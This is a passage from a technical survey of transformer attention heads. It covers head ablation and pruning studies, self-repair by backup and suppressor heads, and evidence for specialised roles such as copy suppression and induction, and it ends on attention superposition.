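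dose = 2(m − v)/Δ.

In this formula, v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the values for the two kinds of statement, and Δ is the value for the opposite kind of statement minus the value for the current kind. A dose of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes it, and −1 reverses it. In the example, zero ablation after a true statement gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(1 − 3) = −2. After a false statement it gives +2, which strengthens the signal instead of removing it. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which other text supplies the replacement value, so a reliable estimate needs many texts.

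Ablating heads one by one takes a separate run for each head, and there are far too many combinations of heads to test them all. Gradient importance scores are a shortcut. Multiply each head's output by a number ξ, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is gone, and compute how steeply the loss changes as ξ moves away from 1:

importance of head h = average of |∂loss/∂ξₕ|.

One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every head on a batch of text. Greedy pruning then removes the lowest-scoring heads, a few at a time. Each score is a slope, so it describes only a small change to one head while all the others are present. Two duplicate heads can both score low because each supplies only half the signal, and greedy pruning may then remove both. The two-head toy layer used earlier to compare the three explanations makes no errors when intact, so its squared error is at a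 minimum and both heads have a slope of zero under all three.

A third method learns which heads to remove. It multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and trains the gates to keep the loss low while leaving few of them open. The natural penalty is the L0 norm, the number of gates that are not zero, but a count changes in jumps and so gives training no gradient to follow. The usual solution is to make each gate random, with some probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1, and to penalise the expected number of open gates:

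total loss = prediction loss + λ Σ P(gateₕ ≠ 0).

Training can adjust these probabilities smoothly, and a larger λ closes more gates. Because the gates train together, this method can keep one of two duplicate heads. But if the model's weights also keep changing, the remaining heads can learn to perform the removed heads' functions. The experiment then measures how many heads a retrained model needs, which may be far fewer than the original model used.

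### Two studies from 2019

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, studied two trained models. One translated English into French, using an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. It had three kinds of attention, each with six layers of 16 heads: within the encoder, within the decoder, and from the decoder to the encoder's output. The other was BERT-base, with 12 layers of 12 heads, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

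They first zeroed each of the encoder's 96 heads, one at a time. The intact model scored 36.05 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. Only 8 removals changed the score significantly, and 4 of those raised it. The largest loss was 0.53 points.

Next they removed all heads but one from a single layer, leaving the other layers intact. Most layers needed only their best head, which in the translation model can write to at most a sixteenth of the residual stream's dimensions. Reducing any one layer of BERT to its best head caused no significant loss of accuracy. The clear exception was the translation model's last layer of attention from the decoder to the encoder, where the loss was 13.56 BLEU. They chose each layer's best head on the test data. When they chose it on separate data, half of the translation model's layers showed a significant loss, and the largest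 was 18.89 BLEU.

Removing heads from the whole model at once did more damage. Michel and colleagues used gradient scores to choose which heads to remove. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT before performance noticeably fell, and removing more made it fall sharply. Translation was most sensitive to losing the heads that attend from the decoder to the encoder, and it collapsed once more than 60% of them were gone. With 80% of the self-attention heads removed from either the encoder or the decoder, the model still had a BLEU score of around 30. This is probably because the decoder can access the source sentence only through its attention to the encoder.

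The effects of removing heads one at a time do not predict the effect of removing many together. Removing 80% of the encoder's heads lowered BLEU by about 6 points, even though the changes measured by removing each of the 96 heads alone add up to a gain of about 2.6. If the heads' effects were independent, removing all of them would improve the translations. This is hard to reconcile with narrow specialists that work independently, because the losses from removing them should roughly add up.

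The gap between important and unimportant heads develops during training. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from a smaller German-to-English model after only one or two passes through the training data, performance fell in proportion to the number removed. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the original score.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed many more heads by learning gates and continuing to train the encoder. Their English-to-Russian model had 48 encoder heads in six layers. They froze the decoder so that it could not take over the encoder's work. On WMT, a standard set of translation data, they removed 38 heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, where sentences are much shorter, keeping just four heads was enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

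The heads with roles that Voita and colleagues could identify, such as attending to a neighbouring word or to a verb's subject, were the last to disappear. With 17 heads left, every identified function still had at least one head. With fewer, functions began to move to other heads, and some heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. When the team put gates on all three kinds of attention, encoder self-attention lost heads first and decoder-to-encoder attention kept them longest.

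Both studies removed about 80% of the encoder's heads, but one lost about 6 BLEU and the other 0.15. The smaller loss was probably due mainly to the extra training, though the models and languages also differed. Functions moved to the surviving heads, so the number of heads removed, 38, is not the number of duplicates in the original model. The extra heads also helped during training, since models trained from scratch with only the few heads that survived the heaviest pruning scored about 0.5 BLEU lower than the pruned models.

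### Heads that are mostly idle

Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. In many language models, a head with no relevant token to attend to puts most of its weight on the first position, which holds a special beginning-of-sequence token. Researchers call this an attention sink.

A head that always attended only to the special token would contribute nothing to the rank of its layer's output. The special token is the same in every text and has nothing before it, so its value vector never changes. The head would therefore add the same vector at every position, and centring removes that vector. If dimensions are counted exactly, about 12 such heads could account for the low rank of Llama-3.1-8B's middle layer as well as 12 complete copies of other heads could, without any overlap between heads.

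Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, measured how much attention each head gives to the first token, its "sink score", in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. They then zeroed heads one at a time and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing a head with a high sink score hardly ever affected accuracy, while removing one with a low score sometimes reduced it. Most high-scoring heads were in the later layers. Some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B also had high scores, and removing heads from those layers occasionally reduced accuracy.

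Removing many sink heads together harms a model in ways that multiple-choice tests mostly don't detect. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Qwen3-4B's average on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.9% to 64.3%, but its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. At a ratio of 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's multiple-choice average fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, while its perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55.

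These heads therefore can't all be idle. A head that gives 90% of its attention to the first token on average might attend entirely to other tokens one time in ten. Sok and colleagues computed the sink scores on MMLU, at the first step of generating an answer, so a head that becomes active only in the middle of a long calculation could still have a high score. If removing such heads causes errors at even a few steps of a long calculation, that can be enough to make the final answer wrong.

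### Redundant for which test?

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, zeroed single heads in four layers of four language models, two of them specialised for mathematics, and tested each version on 500 mathematics problems. In some of the models, removing one particular head in the first layer reduced accuracy to almost zero. They did not explain why. Removing other heads raised accuracy, most strikingly in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where removing a head in layer 15 improved accuracy on counting and probability by 16%.

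Part of this gain is probably luck, because the study reports the best result among many heads. Suppose removing a head changes 10 answers out of 70, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The typical net change would be about 3 answers, but the best of 12 such heads would gain about 5, or 7 percentage points, by chance. Some of the improvement may still be real. Nguyen and colleagues trained a system to choose which head to remove for each question, and it did better than ordinary sampling on two sets of problems. If removing a head really improves accuracy, that head is unlikely to be a spare copy, since losing a copy should make little difference.

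A larger experiment shows that a head can be redundant on one test and important on another. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) learned gates for the 1,200 heads of GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, without changing its weights. The gates had to keep the loss on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from rising. The researchers also took passages from a reconstruction of the training data and counted how many the model continued exactly for 32 tokens when given the first 32.

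| GPT-2-XL | Heads left | WikiText-103 perplexity | Passages recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| 729 selected heads removed | 471 | 9.16 | 473 |
| 729 random heads removed | 471 | 146.82 | 330 |

The model became better at predicting Wikipedia text and lost 91.5% of its recitations. Random removal also destroyed most recitations, but it ruined the model's predictions. The random control for GPT-2-XL should be treated with some caution, because the study reports the same recitation counts for another experiment that removed a different number of heads. Two Pythia models show the same pattern, though, with separate counts for each control.

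After pruning, the model recited only 8.5% of the passages exactly. Exact recitation requires every token to be right, so the model would score this low even if it had a 92.6% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others. Even so, the removed heads had a clear effect on each prediction. On memorised passages, pruning cut the lead of the model's first choice over its second from 7.68 to 3.86 logits (the scores that softmax turns into probabilities). On other passages, the lead fell only from 2.02 to 1.76.

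Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the gates on separate passages from WikiText-103, so choosing heads worked as mild fine-tuning for Wikipedia's style. The better perplexity therefore doesn't mean that the 729 heads were useless or harmful in general. When the researchers trained the gates on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, they removed a different set of heads, 558 in all.

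The choice of test also mattered in the 2019 work. Michel and colleagues could remove 40% of the heads from a BERT model fine-tuned for inference between sentences, but up to 60% from one fine-tuned to classify sentiment. Still, heads that mattered on one dataset tended to matter on another dataset for the same task. The effects of removing each head from the same model had a correlation above 0.5 between the two datasets.

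### Different methods keep different heads

Scoring heads separately can lead a pruning method to keep two similar heads and discard a less important one that does something different. Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, tried to avoid this in BERT by choosing heads that complement one another. Their method has four steps:

1. Describe each head by how its attention patterns differ between classes of input, such as positive and negative reviews.
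2. Group the heads with similar descriptions.
3. Keep the head with the highest gradient score in each group.
4. Fine-tune the smaller model.

On a five-way sentiment test, BERT-large's accuracy fell from 56.8% to 55.5% with 47% of its heads left, and to 53.3% with about 15% left. With two rival methods, accuracy fell to about 31% at the smaller size, but their models were not fine-tuned after pruning. A third rival, which trained the weights and gates together, reached 52.2%, so the benefit of choosing complementary heads may be only about one point. On a sentence-inference test, the third method did slightly better at the smallest size, with 84.5% against 84.0%.

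The two methods often kept different heads. In one BERT-base run, each kept 69 of the 144 heads, and they shared 36, compared with about 33 for two random choices. When each kept 26, they shared 11, compared with about 5 by chance. Many different sets of heads can therefore support similar accuracy after fine-tuning.

This could mean that the original heads were interchangeable, or that training rebuilt the missing functions in the remaining heads. The groups don't show which explanation is right, because Livertovsky and colleagues based them on attention patterns, and heads with the same pattern can still move different information.

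### When the rest of the model compensates

Ablating a single head can also understate its role because later components respond to its removal. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Much of this prediction comes from three heads, called name movers, which attend to the correct name and copy it to the output.

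In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the model's preference for the correct name as the difference between the two names' logits. Removing all three name movers reduced this preference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup name movers made up for most of the loss by increasing their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the team held the backups at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

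In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They removed whole attention layers and compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is removed. If later layers depend on the removed layer, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was usually smaller. In one example, removing attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute more, while other attention layers hardly changed. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason for backups to develop.

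Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for single heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Several families of models partly repaired the loss of many heads in their later layers. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after a head was removed.

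#### Compensation without a backup

Some self-repair comes from the model's final normalization rather than from other heads. Before making its prediction, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head whose output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes the rest 2% larger. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

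Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. The rescaling also depends on the kind of ablation. They looked at the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. Zero ablation shortened the residual stream on all of these tokens, and resample ablation did so on about 91%. But when Gong and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, the backup name movers kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so rescaling does not explain most of that increase.

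Other components compensate because they normally work against the removed head. *Copy Suppression* traces 39% of the self-repair in the name task to two heads that lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. Once the name movers are gone, these heads have less to suppress. This kind of compensation can run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time from Pythia-410M. The backups' contribution grew while the suppression shrank until almost none was left.

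Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general comes from opposition already present in the intact model. They gradually reduced an internal signal for whether a statement was true and measured how 81 later components responded. Of these, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those moved against the signal. A backup that switches on after a failure would show no change at first and then a rise. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name task also responded linearly, and all seven moved against the signal.

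Gong and colleagues' measurements are compatible with this, although the team describes the backups as dormant. The backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their contribution grew gradually as the team removed more name movers. But two narrow tasks cannot establish a general explanation, and most of the components in the true-or-false task were single neurons or directions chosen because their effect on the vocabulary was easy to read.

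Self-repair alone is not evidence that two heads do the same job, because the compensating head may be a backup or a suppressor. A backup supplies a signal similar to the lost one, so it is partly redundant with the head it replaces. A suppressor does the opposite of the head it compensates for, much like the cancelling head in the shared-features example.

### Telling the reasons apart

Removing one duplicate head should do little damage, and removing several together should do much more. The encoder heads and the name movers both fit this prediction. But the prediction comes from a single layer with nothing after it, and in a full model later layers can produce the same pattern without any duplicates. The first-layer head that the mathematics models could not work without may be specialised, or many functions may share it. To find out which, researchers would need to test whether removing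 it damages one ability or many. The suppressing heads are the clearest sign of the cancellation that can occur when heads share features.

Measurements on the intact model will not always be enough. Gong and colleagues proved that scores computed for each head in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Imagine one head that writes nothing unless another head fails, and a second that never writes anything. In the intact model, the two can have the same output, the same gradient and the same effect when removed. The team therefore measured each candidate twice:

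backup score = damage from removing it after the main heads are gone − damage from removing it while they are present.

In the name task, this score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when the team first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the score depends on which heads are missing. It may be less useful elsewhere, since its average rank correlation with a separate measure of repair was only 0.12 across twelve tests covering four mechanisms.

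Each reason for a head being removable calls for a different measurement:

| Possible reason | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Another head in the layer duplicates it | Predict its output from the other heads' outputs, then remove it and rescale the best predictors |
| It is idle | Check whether its output stays nearly constant over a broad range of text |
| The test omits the inputs that need it | Find the inputs where its output is furthest from its average, and ablate it there |
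| Later components compensate | Hold later components at their original outputs during the removal, then remove the head together with suspected backups |

Comparing heads within a layer is the most useful way to explain why that layer's output has low rank. These heads run in parallel, so removing one cannot change the outputs of the others. A backup in a later layer can make a head removable, but it does not change the rank of the output that head contributes to.

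## Do individual heads have specialised roles?

Removing a head can show that a model relies on it, but not what the head does. The specialisation explanation requires each head to have one function that needs few dimensions. Some heads seem to fit this description on particular tasks, but on ordinary text many heads have several functions, or one function so broad that it may need many dimensions.

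### What would establish a role?

To show that a head has a specialised role, researchers need a description precise enough to predict where the head attends and what it writes. They must also show that altering the head changes the model's behaviour as the description predicts. The description must hold across the full range of text the model handles, because a head that looks specialised on a narrow test may have other functions on text the test leaves out.

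Attention patterns alone don't establish that a head has a specialised role. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which very different attention patterns led to identical predictions, and in which removing the tokens that received the most attention often had little effect.

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small (head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero) comes close to meeting all three requirements. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied it in *Copy Suppression* (2023). After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because that word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes other words, such as "war", more likely. Researchers had first noticed this head on the name-completion task, where it seemed only to work against the correct answer.

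The team checked both halves of this description in the weights. For about 96% of tokens in the vocabulary, a query representing the prediction of that token matched the token's own key better than any other. For about 85%, attending to the token made its logit one of the ten that fell most.

They then removed everything else the head does. They kept only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly expected to come next, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' own logits. They scored the result as

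effect explained = 1 − (change in predictions with only copy suppression left) / (change with the head's direct output replaced by its average).

On a broad sample of web text, copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's output. This direct effect accounts for most of the head's effect on the loss. McDougall and colleagues can't predict how strongly the head will act in a given context.

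### Roles in a translation model

Voita and colleagues had already set numerical criteria for three kinds of role in their translation encoders. A head counted as positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same neighbouring position, just before or just after the current token, at least 90% of the time. It counted as syntactic if it picked out a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always guesses the most common distance between the two related words. The table gives the accuracy of the best head for four relations in the English-to-Russian models, with the accuracy of the distance rule in brackets.

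| Relation | WMT data | Film subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Verb to its subject | 45% (35%) | 77% (45%) |
| Verb to its object | 78% (41%) | 61% (46%) |
| Noun to its adjective | 74% (72%) | 81% (80%) |
| Verb to its adverb | 48% (46%) | 38% (33%) |

A head's accuracy is better evidence of a grammatical role when it clearly exceeds the accuracy of always guessing the word at the usual distance. The heads that link verbs to their subjects and objects clearly beat this baseline, but a head that finds a noun's adjective 81% of the time does only slightly better than it.

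The third role was attending to rare words, which a single head in the first layer did. In the subtitle model, when a sentence's rarest word was outside the 500 most common, this head attended to that word 66% of the time and to one of the two rarest words 83% of the time. All four models the team examined had such a head, and it was by far the most important in its layer.

Pruning gave some causal evidence for these roles, since the heads that had them were removed last. Kadem and Zheng report that positional heads were among the least important, but the original paper ranks them among the most important. The descriptions of the roles are incomplete because they cover where the heads attend but not what they output. Several heads also shared a role, tracking the same grammatical relation.

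### Induction heads

The best-known role in language models is induction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. Using random tokens rules out memorised common phrases as an explanation.

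On the text "red seven blue four red", an induction head and its previous-token head should together predict "seven":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | red | seven | blue | four | red |
| Record left by the previous-token head | none | red | seven | blue | four |
| Does the record match "red"? | no | yes | no | no | no |

At position 5, the induction head attends to position 2, where the record matches. Its OV circuit copies the token at position 2, "seven", rather than the record.

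An ordinary one-layer model can't do this, because the key at position 2 contains information about "seven" but not about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at position j with the key at the previous position:

new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁,

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using long contexts, which ordinary one-layer models never did. The team also removed heads from small models without MLPs. Nearly all of the models' improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token depended on induction heads. For their largest models they had no ablations, so the evidence there is mostly correlational.

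Heads can perform the same role through different mechanisms. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism for induction, in which an earlier head attends to the previous "red" and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position after that. Two heads with the same role could therefore read quite different information from the residual stream.

#### One role or several?

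Some heads that pass the induction test also do more abstract work. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one head that attends to the matching words in a translation of the current sentence. Another helped the model apply an invented labelling rule in which, for example, a month and an animal are labelled 0, and a colour and a fruit are labelled 3. This head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the correct category.

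These could be separate functions, or one general function that finds something similar earlier in the text and continues in the same way. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool built at Anthropic for inspecting attention heads, describes a head that fits the general version. In a poem, the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", and so predicts another line break. Its OV circuit copies just as in literal induction, and the only difference is that its QK circuit compares sounds instead of tokens.

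Models often have many induction heads, which can differ in how much matching context they need and so may not be redundant. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) compared two in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. On repeated random tokens, head 5.5 gave about 70% of its attention to the predicted token even when only one preceding token matched. Head 5.1 gave less than 30% in that case, but more than 70% when at least two tokens matched.

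The team then edited passages of real text in which two or more tokens matched so that only one did. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. The two heads are therefore not interchangeable, although their outputs may be similar when both are active.

### Do specialised heads use few dimensions?

Induction should need many dimensions, but other roles seem to need far fewer. Three studies have found that a few dimensions can account for much of a specialised head's behaviour. They measured this in different ways, and none shows that the head as a whole has low rank.

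#### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. They found "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer (A, B, C or D) and raise that letter's logit. Each head has a width of 128. To find out how many of those dimensions the task uses, the team took four steps:

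1. Record each head's query at the final token, and its keys at the four labels, on 1,024 prompts.
2. Subtract the average query from the queries and the average key from the keys.
3. Find the three directions along which the combined set varies most.
4. Project the queries and keys onto these three directions, compute the attention pattern again, and use it in place of the original at the final token.

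The three-dimensional version kept only about 65% to 80% of the variance in queries and keys, but its performance on this task was not measurably different from the full version's.

The number three probably reflects the test. The keys formed one cluster for each of the four labels, and four points span at most three dimensions once their mean is subtracted. A test with ten labels might have needed as many as nine dimensions.

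When the researchers replaced the labels A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the same three-dimensional subspace recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The subspace therefore seems to represent partly "the nth item in a list" and partly the particular letters. The researchers also tried numbers as labels, but Chinchilla did badly on those questions even without any intervention. For values, a three-dimensional subspace fitted to the original labels worked poorly on new ones, as expected if values encode the identity of the letter.

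#### Pointing to an item in GPT-2

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for narrow channels between heads in GPT-2 small. In the name-completion task, several inhibition heads stop a name mover head from attending to the repeated name. Merullo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each inhibition head's OV circuit into 64 components, each of which reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to one direction. They measured how strongly each component connects to the name mover's QK circuit. In head 8.6, one component's connection strength was five standard deviations above the average, far higher than that of any of the other 63.

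To test these components, the researchers measured the name mover's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. This difference was about 0.7 in the intact model. Keeping only the best-connected component in each inhibition head preserved less than half of it (0.3). Keeping only the component with the largest singular value, which is the strongest direction in the head's weights, preserved almost none (0.04).

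The best-connected components seem to encode a name's position rather than the name itself. Moving head 8.10's output along its one direction switched the name mover's attention between the first and second names, regardless of which was correct. Kissane and colleagues found that the position signal reaching the inhibition heads depends on the word "and". The model kept 93% of its preference for the correct name when the names and the distances between them changed but the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". It kept 43% when the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside".

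Merullo and colleagues then tested longer lists. Each prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one, and the model has to supply the missing object. One component could steer the name mover only to the first or last object. The main components of three inhibition heads together span a three-dimensional space whose regions correspond to different items. With more than about nine items, the regions became small and fragmented.

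Setting the three components to values in a suitable region raised accuracy on three objects from 64% to 86%, and on eight objects to about 51%, roughly the model's normal accuracy on four. The researchers used the position of the correct answer to choose the region, so the gain shows that the space controls the model's choice, but not that the model could improve without that information. Three heads share this space, each supplying one dimension.

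However, Merullo and colleagues found no dominant component in the connection between a previous-token head and an induction head. This fits the connection's job, since a record of the previous token has to distinguish thousands of tokens, while a pointer needs few directions.

#### Image attributes in vision transformers

Vision transformers process patches of an image much as language models process tokens. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, measured head outputs in five families of these models on 80,000 images. The first principal component of a head's output explained about 50% of the variance in early layers but about 10% in late layers, where more components were needed to explain 99% of it.

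Yet they looked in the late layers for heads with distinctive roles. In OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, they found one head for seasons, one for shades of grey and one for numbers. The numbers head stood out on two sets of digit images. For some late heads, text descriptions matched to the first component alone were nearly the same as those matched to the whole output. For others, the descriptions differed considerably, so these heads' roles seem to involve several components.

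Basile and colleagues call the heads low-dimensional partly because of a second measure, the number of variables needed to describe the data even if it lies on a curved surface. For example, a circle spans two dimensions, but one variable is enough to specify a point on it. Among late heads, this number fell towards the end of the model while the number of principal components kept rising. Only the number of principal components, which is a linear measure, bears on the rank of an attention layer's output.

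The team also tested which heads matter for classifying images. They added up the direct contributions of only 5% of OpenCLIP's heads and discarded everything else. With heads chosen using labelled images, average accuracy on ten datasets was 73%, against 70% for the full model and 33% for random heads. On handwritten digits, it rose from 54% to 85%. The discarded heads had still influenced the chosen ones, so the result concerns only what each head contributes directly to the output.

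In another experiment, the researchers trained a weight for each principal component of each head, keeping enough components to cover 90% of the variance. Average accuracy reached 91%, compared with 92% when they included all components and the MLPs. The smaller version had about 13,200 weights for 384 heads, an average of about 34 of the 64 components per head. Even these specialised vision heads spread most of their variance over about half of their dimensions.

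### Three heads on ordinary text

A head that needs three dimensions for one task may use its other dimensions for something else. Luger and colleagues looked for these other uses in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, by examining heads on a broad range of text instead of one task.

#### Three unrelated jobs

Earlier work had identified a head in an early layer that helps to measure the width of a line of text. It attends from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that it does two other things:

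- **Years.** The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- **Long words.** The model splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret".

A head's weight matrices can discard the differences between tokens. The researchers therefore took the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest and applied principal component analysis to its queries, keys and outputs. In all three, the behaviours formed separate clusters within the first few components. These behaviours accounted for most of the examples the researchers inspected.

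The head attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, although the model splits every year up to 1999 in the same way. The team found this limit only by trying each year in the same sentence, after the examples and the analysis of features had failed to reveal it.

#### One broad job

Another head was known to help select the answer to multiple-choice questions, much like Chinchilla's correct letter heads. On ordinary text, the examples that activated it most included sentiment classification and dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions.

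The head seems to work the same way in all of these uses. Its keys mark content that the model has identified as relevant, its queries indicate that the model is about to produce such content, and its OV circuit copies the content the head attends to. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud without clusters.

Luger and colleagues also found that the head's key matrix maps several features for "this is the relevant content" close together, although they are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. For the line-width head's year behaviour, by contrast, the features most closely related to a year were all about years.

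The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single function, but they checked only a handful of examples in detail and don't have a description precise enough to test on the rest. The absence of clusters is weak evidence of a single function, because separate behaviours could differ along directions that the leading components don't capture.

#### A role that is only partly explained

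A third head, in a middle layer, attends mostly between places, people and teams. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in the same country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, compared with the 20% expected by chance, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The head's weights help explain this. In the residual stream, a country and its cities have slightly similar vectors, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the average cosine is −0.47 for the country's own cities, so they receive low scores, and close to zero for cities elsewhere.

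The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at the "a", so the later head was in effect still connecting a country to something from a different one. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as this explanation predicts. But replacing it with 51 other African countries gave a median attention of 0.27, so being a different country accounts for only part of the original 0.87. Many of the head's other examples didn't clearly fit the rule, and some weren't about places.

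This head shows that a narrow test can mislead. A score of 98% establishes that the behaviour is real and reliable on sentences of that form, but not that it is the head's main function. Luger and colleagues' experiments also mainly measure what changes the head's attention, rather than how much each behaviour affects the model's predictions.

### How common are heads with one job?

Kissane and colleagues tried to interpret all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They trained sparse autoencoders on the concatenated head outputs Z, where each of a layer's 12 heads has its own 64 numbers. Each feature's direction therefore divides into 12 slices, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature:

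share of head k = length of slice k / sum of the lengths of all 12 slices.

The researchers inspected the ten features with the largest shares in each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they concluded that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks. Heads in the first four layers dealt mainly with individual tokens and short phrases, and heads in the middle layers with more abstract concepts. Heads in the last layer again dealt mostly with grammar and word pairs.

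The features of head 10.2 suggested that it does two unrelated jobs: repeating a digit from earlier in the text and completing web addresses. To check this without using autoencoders, the researchers built a test for each job and ablated each head in the layer. Removing head 10.2 increased the loss most on both tests.

The 90% figure is a rough estimate because it depends on how broadly one defines a job. Haiku's answer-selection head uses one set of features for multiple-choice questions and a completely different set for sentiment. Someone who saw ten such features might reasonably count several jobs where Luger and colleagues suspect one. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed such patterns. The method can also miss functions, since a head whose ten leading features agree may have others among its weaker features.

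### Why rank does not measure specialisation

A head's output may occupy many dimensions because the head does several narrow jobs or one broad job. An effective rank of 20 could come from ten unrelated tasks that need two dimensions each, or from a single copying task that needs all 20, and the singular values would not distinguish these cases. Even if every head in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B had exactly one function, each could still fill its 128 dimensions.

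A low rank is not conclusive either, because rank also depends on how often the head does each job. Suppose a head has three unrelated jobs. Its outputs for each job lie along a separate direction, perpendicular to the other two, with equal strength and an average of zero. If the jobs are equally common, the head's effective rank is 3. If one job accounts for 98% of the tokens and the others for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.8, although the head's weights and functions are the same.

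A head can have several functions without storing them in overlapping directions. Luger and colleagues point out that an MLP neuron writes along a single direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its functions apart. A head can write each function in different directions, so later layers can tell them apart using that head alone. Luger and colleagues don't know whether their line-width head does this. To test whether such a head is really several units, they suggest finding weights for three separate heads, each performing one of its jobs, and checking whether together they reproduce the original output.

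## Is one computation spread over several heads?

Under the attention superposition hypothesis, one head can have several functions, and a single computation can be spread over several heads. If such spreading is common, a list of what each head does will miss computations that appear only when the heads' outputs are added together. There is good evidence that some computations are spread in this way, but much less evidence that the spreading lowers the rank of attention outputs.

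### More rules than heads

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* introduced the idea with small one-layer transformers trained on random tokens, in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "A … B predicts C", such as "keep … in" predicting "mind". All the rules began with the same A, and the correct C depended on B.

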